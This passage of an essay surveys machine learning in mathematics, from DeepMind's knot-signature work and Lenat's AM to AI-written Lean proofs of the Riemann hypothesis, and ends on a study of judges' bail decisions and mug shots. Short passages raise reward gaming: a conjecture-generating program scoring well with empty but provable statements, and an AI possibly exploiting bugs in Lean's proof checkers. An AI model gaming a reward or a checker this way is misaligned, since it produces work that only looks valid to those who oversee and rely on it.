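Davies and colleagues then calculated the saliency of each input, using the averaged form given earlier. The three most salient inputs were $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. A new network trained on these three alone did as well as the first.

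The mathematicians, not the network, worked out the formula for the slope, by thinking about how the three numbers fit together geometrically. DeepMind says in *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* that saliency and similar techniques "guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity". A linear model that used only the slope then matched the network's 78% by predicting a signature of roughly half the slope.

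### A conjecture that agreed with the data

The researchers' first conjecture was that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2,$$

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported it. By a common rule of thumb, if 2.7 million random cases contain no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up fewer than about one in 900,000 cases of that kind. Few claims in medicine or biology ever have that much data behind them.

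Davies and colleagues still suspected that certain unusual knots might break the rule. They generated 35,870 knots from braids of four, five or six strands, with a heavily twisted pattern repeated up to ten times, and found counterexamples.

Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomašev (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why twisting causes trouble. Take a few neighbouring strands of a knot and give them more and more full twists, as if wringing out a towel. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists one adds, but the slope and signature can keep growing. If the strands all run in the same direction, each extra twist eventually changes them by about these amounts:

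| Strands twisted together | Change in slope | Change in twice the signature | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 1 |

With an odd number of strands, the gap grows by about 1 per twist. Since the volume hardly changes, the gap eventually exceeds any bound of the form $c_1\text{vol}+c_2$.

The original data did not reveal the problem because it contained few, if any, knots that twist the same three strands many times. A full twist of three strands uses six crossings, so a knot with 16 crossings has room for only two. A random diagram with 80 crossings has room for more, but it will rarely twist the same three strands repeatedly. Missing data could also have hidden some awkward cases, since the software failed to calculate the injectivity radius, a measurement that later proved important, for 5.2% of the census knots.

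The conjecture was also easy to fit to data, because it says only that suitable constants exist. For any finite list of knots they do, since one can set $c_2$ above the largest gap on the list. Data could cast doubt on the conjecture if the constants had to keep rising as the knots became more complicated, but refuting it would require an argument about an infinite family of knots, and establishing it would require a proof.

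This kind of failure is common in knot theory. The knot theorist Colin Adams warns that many conjectures based on fairly simple knots have been disproved by more complicated ones. In *Learning knot invariants across dimensions*, Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict one invariant from another with more than 99% accuracy. The theoretical explanation for its success is the "knight move conjecture", which holds for every knot in the dataset, but which mathematicians have disproved in general.

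### The theorem

The statement that the mathematicians finally proved is that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le \frac{c\,\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}.$$

The injectivity radius, inj, measures how narrow the space is away from the cusp, and is roughly half the length of the shortest loop there that cannot shrink to a point. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop, which makes the right-hand side large enough to allow the gap that disproved the first conjecture.

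In outline, the proof uses a formula of Gordon and Litherland that gives the signature from any surface, even a one-sided one, whose edge is the knot. The formula contains a number for how the edge winds around the knot, plus a correction no larger than the number of basic loops on the surface. The mathematicians choose a surface whose edge is as close as possible to perpendicular to the meridian, so that the winding number is close to the natural slope. They then have to show that the surface does not have too many basic loops. Filling a space of volume $V$ with pieces of width $r$ takes about $V/r^3$ pieces, which is why the theorem contains a cube.

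The proof does not use the 2.7 million knots or the network, so a bug in the training code would not affect the theorem. This fits Duede's argument that opacity is harmless when scientists can justify an idea by other means.

The bound is true but can be a poor estimate of the gap. As one adds $q$ full twists, the length of the shortest loop shrinks roughly as $1/q^2$, so the bound grows roughly as $q^6$, while the actual gap grows only in proportion to $q$. The mathematicians therefore proved a refined version, which corrects the slope for short loops that wind around the knot an odd number of times and bounds the remaining gap by a linear function of the volume. This is close to the first conjecture, with a correction for the knots that refuted it.

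The theorem doesn't give the value of $c$. The datasets show that it must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues suggest that 0.3 might be enough. The theorem does not prove that suggestion, which is based on the same kind of evidence as the first conjecture.

The theorem also makes the slope useful for other problems. Together with Murasugi's result, it implies that a surface extending into the fourth dimension must have at least

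$$\frac14\left(|\text{slope}(K)|-\frac{c\,\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}\right)$$

holes. One can therefore learn something about four-dimensional surfaces by measuring a parallelogram in three-dimensional geometry. Another application is to Dehn surgery, in which one removes a tube around the knot and glues it back differently to make a new space. The signature limits which of these surgeries can produce a space without a hyperbolic geometry.

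### How much the network mattered

Nine days after the *Nature* article appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that it greatly overstated the role of deep learning. He divides the knot project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. Those two steps showed that the signature could be predicted and that three measurements were enough to predict it. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, suspected the counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis thinks the software that calculated the invariants was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

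Davis also argues that the problem did not need deep learning, which is most useful when there are thousands of low-level inputs, such as the pixels of an image. This problem had about a dozen inputs, only three of which mattered, and a simple formula related those three to the signature. He thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, would have been more suitable. He accepts the mathematics and says he knows little about knot theory.

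Later experiments support him on the size of the network. *KAN* (2024), which introduces a type of network designed to be easier to interpret, repeated the prediction with 81.6% accuracy using about 200 adjustable parameters. The original network had about 300,000 by that paper's count. A laboratory at Georgia Tech then reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters.

But the simplest statistics would probably have missed part of the answer. Replacing a knot by its mirror image reverses the signs of the signature $\sigma$ and of $\mu_r$ but leaves $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ unchanged. In a collection that contains each knot and its mirror image, $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ are therefore uncorrelated with $\sigma$. A table of correlations or a linear regression would have picked out $\mu_r$ and missed the other two. Finding all three requires a method that can detect inputs acting in combination,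 though not necessarily a large neural network. An expert who saw $\mu_r$ at the top of the list might also have guessed the rest.

In the original article, Davies and colleagues describe the method as a "test bed for intuition", a quick way to find out whether a suspected relation exists and which quantities to think about. They never claimed that the network produced the conjecture. With a network, they did not have to guess the form of the relation in advance. The settings needed no tuning, and training took at most several hours on one graphics processor. They also point out that this connection had been overlooked in a heavily studied field. Simpler methods could have found it, but apparently nobody had tried them on the right pair of invariants.

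Outside mathematicians were also divided about the method. TechTalks' *DeepMind’s AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) quotes the knot theorist Mark Brittenham, who was impressed by the method's ability to find surprising connections. Adam Zsolt Wagner, who uses machine learning in mathematics, said it could save people weeks or months spent on false statements, but was unsure how widely it would apply.

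Davis seems right that the network's part was small, and that "guiding intuition" is a generous term for a list of three important inputs. But the list did save the mathematicians from examining every combination of a dozen measurements. The dispute is about credit and which tools to use next time, and its outcome doesn't affect the truth of the theorem.

### Whether the network used the slope

The proof also doesn't show that the network had learned the concept. Davies and colleagues say that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the network had extracted, because a linear model based on the slope is equally accurate. Equal accuracy isn't enough to show this, since two models that each predict the signature correctly for 78% of knots could both be correct on as few as 56% of them. One would have to compare the two models' mistakes, as with the ophthalmologists and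 the network that inspired their lesson.

A more direct test would take the network trained on only three inputs and double both $\lambda$ and $\mu$. This leaves $\lambda/\mu$ unchanged, so a network that relied on the slope should give the same prediction. If the prediction changed, the network would be using some other combination of the same numbers. The *Nature* article doesn't report such a test.

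The saliency scores can't settle the question. *KAN* found $\mu_r$ to be the most important input and says that the original study had found $\mu_i$. Used alone, $\mu_r$ gave 65.0% accuracy and $\mu_i$ gave 43.8%. The mirror-image argument explains the difference, since the sign of a signature can't be determined from $\mu_i$ alone. But an input can have a high saliency score even if it has little predictive value on its own. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, says that this form of saliency is apparently "very brittle" in practice, although Williamson was on the team that used it successfully. In the knot study an incorrect ranking would have done little harm, because the mathematicians needed only the right three inputs and then had a proof.

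### Rival formulas

The natural slope may not be the best possible concept for predicting signatures. *KAN* used its networks to generate other formulas from the same three measurements and compared them with the slope:

| Formula | Accuracy | Share of variation in the signature explained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural slope | 83.1% | 94.6% |
| Long expression with exponentials and trigonometric functions | 84.0% | 94.7% |
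| Ratio similar to the slope, with fitted coefficients | 82.8% | 94.6% |
| Ratio that leaves out $\mu_i$ | 77.8% | 92.5% |

The long expression did slightly better than the slope, but it has more than 20 fitted numbers and no evident geometric meaning, so a mathematician would have little idea how to begin proving anything about it. The slope has a simple interpretation as a path across a torus, and the proof uses that path. Being useful to mathematicians in this way is a strong reason to prefer the slope, though it doesn't make the slope's predictions more accurate.

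The theorem also does not single out the slope. The right-hand side never falls below some fixed positive number, so we could add to the slope any quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, or round the slope to the nearest even number, and the theorem would still hold with a larger $c$. The refined theorem suggests that, for heavily twisted knots, the corrected slope is more closely related to the signature than the original slope is. The proof establishes a relation involving the slope, but mathematicians have to judge by other means whether the definition is worth having.

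### What others have built on it

One sign of a good definition is that other people use it. Davies and colleagues expected the natural slope to have many other applications in the field. The paper containing the proof passed peer review in 2022 and appeared in *Geometry & Topology* in 2024, but later papers that use the natural slope as a tool are hard to find.

Researchers have mostly taken up the method instead. Craven and colleagues, who called the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory, ran nearly 200,000 automated experiments to see which invariants could predict which others. They rediscovered several known relations and found correlations that existing theory doesn't explain. Their most interesting results linked individual invariants, so relations like the slope's, which need several measurements, may be rare or hard to detect. *KAN* also searched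 for relations among 18 knot invariants without choosing one to predict. Its 200 networks found three, all already known. *How to use deep learning to identify sufficient conditions and make conjectures* (2025) builds on the same approach, and a textbook by Chen and Jiang, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), has a section on the knot result.

The *Nature* article's second result seems to have stimulated more new mathematics, although its main claim was still a conjecture. It concerns a 40-year-old problem in representation theory, the study of symmetry, about whether certain large graphs determine certain polynomials. Some of the graphs have 362,880 nodes, and even Davis agrees that deep learning played a much larger part here. Saliency highlighted cube-like structures in the graphs, which led to a proved formula and to a broader conjecture that would solve the problem for an important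 family of cases. The team had checked this conjecture on about three million examples, slightly more than the number of knots in the slope dataset. By 2023, Williamson could list four papers by other mathematicians that the work had stimulated.

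## Machine-made definitions and proofs too long to read

Mathematicians proved a theorem about the natural slope, but nobody could prove its definition, because a definition doesn't assert anything and can only be judged by whether it is worth having. For example, the primes are defined as the whole numbers with exactly two divisors, which excludes 1. Counting 1 as a prime would not be a mistake, but then 6 would equal 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way would need an exception. The usual definition is better because it keeps the theorem simple. No theorems yet use a definition that a machine has just proposed, so researchers have to estimate its worth with a proxy.

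### AM and its scores for interest

Douglas Lenat tried this in AM, a program he wrote for his 1976 Stanford thesis. AM couldn't prove anything. It started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating concepts, finding examples of them and rating them. Each concept had a score for its worth. Each task on AM's agenda had a priority based on the scores of the concepts involved and the reasons the rules gave for doing it. AM always took the task with the highest priority.

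One of AM's rules of thumb was to look at the extreme cases of any function that seemed interesting. For the function that lists a number's divisors, these include numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly two are the primes. Other rules raised the score of a concept that had some examples but not too many, or that AM had reached by two different routes. In this way AM arrived at counting, addition, multiplication and primes. It also conjectured that numbers factor into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

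In a 1984 critique, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's descriptions of AM did not always match the program, and that some of the rules that took it from lists to numbers looked as if Lenat had written them for that one discovery. A user could also steer AM by telling it that a concept was interesting. Readers therefore couldn't tell from a list of discoveries how much credit belonged to the general rules and how much to Lenat, who knew where number theory led. Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM also owed a lot to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. Small changes to a short Lisp program often produce another meaningful piece of mathematics.

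### A program that rediscovers holes

One way to separate a program's contribution from its author's is to remove parts of the program and see what it still finds. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues did this in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), using a target whose value nobody disputes.

In 1758 Euler conjectured that a solid with flat faces always satisfies $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are its numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has $8-12+6=2$. But a picture frame, which has a hole through it, has $16-32+16=0$. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with three quantities called Betti numbers. For a closed surface, $b_0$ is the number of separate pieces and $b_1$ is, in the simplest cases, twice the number of holes. If the surface is in one piece, $b_2$ is 1 when it has two distinct sides and 0 when it doesn't.

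To calculate them, one divides the surface into triangles and writes down two matrices. The matrix $\partial_1$ records which vertices lie at the ends of each edge, and $\partial_2$ records which edges surround each triangle. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and its nullity is the number of columns left over. Then

$$b_0=V-\operatorname{rank}\partial_1,\qquad b_1=\operatorname{null}\partial_1-\operatorname{rank}\partial_2,\qquad b_2=\operatorname{null}\partial_2.$$

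Since $E=\operatorname{rank}\partial_1+\operatorname{null}\partial_1$ and $F=\operatorname{rank}\partial_2+\operatorname{null}\partial_2$, it follows at once that

$$V-E+F=b_0-b_1+b_2.$$

For a tetrahedron, $V=4$, $E=6$, $F=4$ and both ranks are 3. The Betti numbers are therefore 1, 0 and 1, and both sides equal 2. The proof takes one line of algebra once the Betti numbers are defined, but finding the right definitions took more than a century.

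Aggarwal and colleagues gave their system the sizes, ranks and nullities of the two matrices for triangulated spheres and tori (doughnut surfaces). A "conjecturing agent" steers a program that builds statements from these numbers and from symbols for arithmetic and logic. A "skeptical agent" chooses which surfaces the program gets data on. The researchers' code translates each statement into Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof, and an automatic prover tries to prove it from basic linear algebra. The conjecturing agent gets its largest reward when the prover succeeds and a small reward for longer statements. The skeptical agent loses as much from a successful proof as the conjecturing agent gains. Each round ends when a proof succeeds or after 50 attempts. No reward depends on whether a statement uses $V-E+F$ or a Betti number.

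The researchers ran each version for 15 rounds:

| Version | Statements | Share with $V-E+F$ | Share with $b_1$ | Share of proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 410 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proof | 750 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random errors in the proof score | 750 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Statement-building program alone | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

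The reward for proof made almost no difference to how often $V-E+F$ appeared, but it raised the rate for $b_1$. This resembles the history, in which people noticed $V-E+F$ as a pattern in data and later defined Betti numbers to explain it. The percentages correspond to about 23 statements with $b_1$ from the full system and 24 from the version with no reward for proof, so the reward seems to have reduced the number of attempts needed more than it increased the number of finds. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 rounds, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

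Some of the statements connect the two sides of the formula. For example, the statement that if $V-E+F=b_2$ then $b_0=b_1$ is correct and involves all six quantities. Others are trivial ("$E=E$") or false. One of the proved statements assumes both $b_1=0$ and $b_1=2$. No surface satisfies both, so any conclusion follows, and Lean is right to accept the proof. The researchers added simple checks against degenerate statements, but this example shows how a program could score well by producing long, provable statements with no mathematical content.

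The objection to AM also applies here to some extent. The system was given ranks and nullities, and $b_1$ can be computed from them with a single subtraction. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the historical breakthrough was realising that such matrices describe shape, and that their experiments may not fully control for having supplied that insight. They reply that the statement-building program had the same inputs and never found $b_1$. That is a good answer to the charge that the inputs alone explain the discovery, and Lenat had no similar comparison.

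They also gave the numbers, as eight unlabelled columns, to language models that already knew this area of topology well. Over 60 runs with mild hints, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised what the data described 12 times and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten runs and Astra in one of ten. The comparison with the smaller system is not quite fair, because people interpreted that system's formulas for it, while the language models had to interpret the numbers themselves. Fable's score may also be too high, because most models trained after the paper's first version appeared could recall details of it. Astra typically described the data exactly, as points on two parallel lines, but missed what a mathematician would want to know, which is that one line is for spheres and the other for tori.

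### Four proxies for a definition's worth

Lenat wrote AM's measures of interest by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) has a language model write and improve them instead. Its method, EvoAbstract, produces rules for scoring which concepts to develop, and these led to significantly better discovery of concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written rules did. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) studies what interests human mathematicians, so that discovery programs can select their output to match. Testing such rules on textbook concepts has the same weakness as matching gene-model features to a database, because a rule that passes could still give a low score to a concept that opens a new subject.

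Mathematicians judge definitions partly by how often other people use them. But a simple count of uses is easy to inflate, because a program can define something pointless and then prove 10,000 small lemmas about it. Counting only uses by people who did not create the definition would help, but these can take years to appear, and few have appeared so far for the natural slope.

Shorter proofs are another good sign, since a useful concept replaces many steps with one. But a proof can also get shorter because the difficulty has moved into a definition. If a program calls an even number "splendid" when it is the sum of two primes, it can state Goldbach's conjecture in a few words, but it is no closer to proving it. Any measure of proof length therefore has to include the length of the definition and the work of showing that something satisfies it.

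The Betti numbers are valuable partly because they connect geometry with algebra. But a program can easily produce connections that mean nothing. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, it linked the surfaces to a topic in number theory through the equation

$$c(2c-1)-(c-1)(2c+1)=1.$$

This is true for every number $c$, so it gives no information about surfaces in particular. The model made the same kind of link in seven of 70 runs.

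Researchers can also ask mathematicians which definitions interest them, or train a model on their answers. A program rewarded for pleasing mathematicians could learn to use fashionable words and imitate recent successes. As in construct validity, the four proxies are more convincing together, because gaming each one takes a different trick. For example, a program that generates ten thousand pointless lemmas would not thereby shorten anyone else's proof.

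### The zeros of the zeta function

Solving a famous problem used to be a fairly reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. In 2026 that became less clear, and the best example concerns the Riemann zeta function. For $s$ greater than 1 it is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that apart from $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, every zero lies on the line where the real part of $s$ is ½.

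Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, raised this bound to 67.2%. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. After its first 650 ideas failed, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and two of those copies developed the main ideas.

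People can follow the argument. It combines a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, who had freed an older method from the need to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Claude built a quadratic form, which one can picture as a large symmetric matrix, in which zeros on the line give rise to a positive part and zeros off it to a negative part. It then used an inequality based on averages. Anthropic's post doesn't write the inequality out, but a standard one of this kind says that if a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with a positive sum, the number of positive eigenvalues is at least

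$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For example, if the eigenvalues add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, at least seven must be positive, whatever the individual eigenvalues are. Two mathematicians at Anthropic condensed the proof into a short note for experts, and two outside specialists examined the full paper.

The new step was to treat the positive and negative parts together. Others could try this method elsewhere, although it is not obviously a new concept. It is also the only part of the result likely to last, because the 67.2% figure was out of date by November.

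On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so a version in ordinary mathematical prose would also have been too long to read.

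Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. At 68 lines to a page, it would fill about 1,100 pages, fewer than some human proofs, though compact code may need more explanation. The group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long, so length is a poor measure of how well people can understand a proof.

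### What Lean certifies

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to judge a machine-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checking software.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) reports that the 17 million lines passed all four checks within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was the intended statement, and several checkers written by different people accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes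 a separate check of every file, and later of the 76,000-line version, with the same result.

Using several checkers matters because they are unlikely to share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that researchers using AI found a burst of bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that some people feared an AI system might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote one of the two checkers that have their own proofs, has not seen a system do this without being asked.

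No checker can tell whether a formal definition matches what people meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical but won't accept a proof of it. A definition that makes the statement true but much easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because then the proof goes through and nothing looks wrong.

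For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is very small. The formal statement is short and belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added. This happened well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definitions to help Alpöge. Fixing the definitions in advance is like fixing a blood test's formula and cut-off before trying it on new patients.

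Other statements need far more trust. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, in a library written by AI, and had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. If the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if the theorem says only that every simple group is on the list, it would still be true with an extra entry that doesn't belong, so the proof wouldn't reveal that error.

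A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code does not state the main theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), reports that in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. The theorem is not in doubt, because Lean checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the idea is studying an argument that Lean did not check, and the same will be true of any guide to the Riemann proof until someone formalises the guide.

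### What people have taken from the Riemann proof

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of the release, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. Alpöge and two colleagues had written a readable proof about the Euler equations. A paper on the Navier–Stokes equations followed a strategy that experts had expected, but it needed rewriting. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields.

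The second version of Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems and dated November 22, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The main inequality depends on 13 other hypotheses, which the guide adopts without proof. The guide also works through the simplest case in full.

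The main inequality is the best candidate so far for an idea that people could reuse. Someone could try to prove similar bounds for functions that Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover. But a reader of the guide can't yet explain why the inequality holds, and the new mathematics probably lies in that explanation.

The shortened proof makes a more systematic search possible. Researchers could replace each definition in the 76,000 lines with its full meaning wherever it appears and measure how much longer the proof becomes. Most definitions will be bookkeeping, but a few may save thousands of lines. Mathematicians could study those first and try them on other problems. They would be using proof length as a proxy to choose candidates, then judging those candidates by a second proxy, whether they are useful elsewhere.

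### Truth without understanding

In *After Math* (2026), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. People couldn't previously write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, but a machine can now produce one that isn't intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was an answer but not yet clearly a solution. They add that an inspiring argument with gaps can hold a field back as badly as an unintelligible proof.

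Duede's earlier argument, that opacity is harmless once an idea has been justified, therefore holds only for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. Someone who wants to learn from an opaque proof is no better off than someone reading a network's weights.

In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the problem was valuable mainly for the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. Once the answer is known, fewer people may try. On the other hand, researchers who know that a proof exists also know that they won't waste their effort by looking for a readable one.

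In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They are right that the proxy has weakened. It worked because people needed new ideas to solve hard problems, and explained those ideas to get the credit.

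In their conversation *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich suppose that AI can solve any problem without human help and explain its work better than people can. Koberda argues that people would still need to understand enough to evaluate what machines do. That gives understanding a practical purpose, since only people who understand the subject can check whether a formal definition matches what they meant.

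### Whether machines now invent concepts

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, denies that AI has shown it can create new concepts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) asks what quantity a machine could have minimised to discover algebra or calculus. He contrasts Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's concepts transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman thinks AI has produced achievements like Abel's. He accepts that many of its recent results are correct, but says a machine can settle a conjecture without a new concept, by extending known methods or by sheer computation.

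Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing insightful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. His essay appeared in October, before Alpöge's proof, and now looks too sceptical about what optimisation can do. The homology experiment is small, but it produced Betti numbers from rewards for length and proof, which shows that optimisation can find a concept that its reward doesn't describe.

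That does not show that Tsimerman is right about definitions. In the homology experiment, people chose the ingredients and knew what to look for. Aggarwal and colleagues, who had reason to say otherwise, wrote on November 30 that no AI system had yet independently produced a concept as clear and significant as homology or a group.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as inventing a concept. Machines already write enormous numbers of formal definitions, and some of those in the Riemann proof are probably new. Klainerman means a concept that reorganises a subject for the people who study it, which nobody can recognise until people have learned and used it. Galois died in 1832, and his main work wasn't published until 1846. Two weeks after Alpöge's release, the lack of a celebrated new concept is very weak evidence that the proof doesn't contain one.

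## What judges see in a defendant's face, and what they ought to see

Unlike mathematicians, researchers who study how people judge one another can't prove theorems that use a new concept, but they often have large records of past decisions. If a machine-found concept predicts those decisions in new cases, that is good evidence about how people decide, but not about how they should decide.

In the United States, a judge usually decides within two days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait typically lasts two to four months. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan used a neural network to look for other influences on judges that nobody had thought of.

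They collected 51,751 usable arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, made between 2017 and early 2020. They trained their models on 22,696 of these and tested them on 9,604 others, in which judges had jailed 23.3% of the defendants. They left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the article.

One model, a network, saw only the mug shot. Another saw the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age and sex.

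| Information used to predict the judge's decision | AUROC | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mug shot, charge, record, age and sex | 0.780 | 11% |
| Mug shot alone | 0.625 | 3.3% |
| Traits already thought to influence judges | 0.586 | 1.6% |
| The two features that the study went on to name | 0.553 | 0.6% |

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. The higher figure compares how far each model's AUROC is above 0.5, which gives 0.125 out of 0.280, or 45%. The lower figure compares the shares of variation explained, about 3% out of 11%. Both figures cover only the predictable variation, and even the full model leaves 89% of the total variation unexplained.

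The face still matters a lot in practice. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest-scoring faces 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people charged with violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

### Traits people already knew about

The researchers tested whether the network had merely rediscovered that judges treat men and women differently. They paid people online to rate the photographs for skin colour and for four impressions already studied by psychologists: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They combined these ratings with age, sex, race and strangers' guesses about whom the judge had jailed. Together, these variables explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained 19.5%. Holding them fixed reduced the link between the network's score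 and the judges' decisions only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62.

The strangers' guesses were meant to capture anything people can recognise in a face but can't name. Each stranger saw 50 pairs of defendants of the same sex, race and age group, and learned after each guess which one the judge had jailed. The strangers were right 51.4% of the time.

That looks much worse than the network's AUROC of 0.625, but the network's test cases were not matched, so it could score higher by using a defendant's sex. In a later sample of 360 observations from pairs matched for sex and race, its AUROC was only about 0.58.

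### Altered faces

To find out what the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan first considered saliency maps. They tried one on a network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Like the maps of the retina, it also couldn't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction.

They therefore trained an image generator on 33,100 mug shots. The generator $G$ turns a list of 512 numbers, $z$, into a realistic face, and the first network gives that face a predicted chance of jail, $m(G(z))$. Starting from a random face, a program repeatedly makes the change

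$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_z$ gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Subtracting the step lowers the prediction. Changing the pixels directly would soon produce something that no longer looked like a face, but changing $z$ keeps the image realistic. The result is a pair of similar faces with very different predictions, such as 13% and 41%.

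The method worked for age, a feature that everyone knows. When the researchers altered faces to look older or younger, people picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

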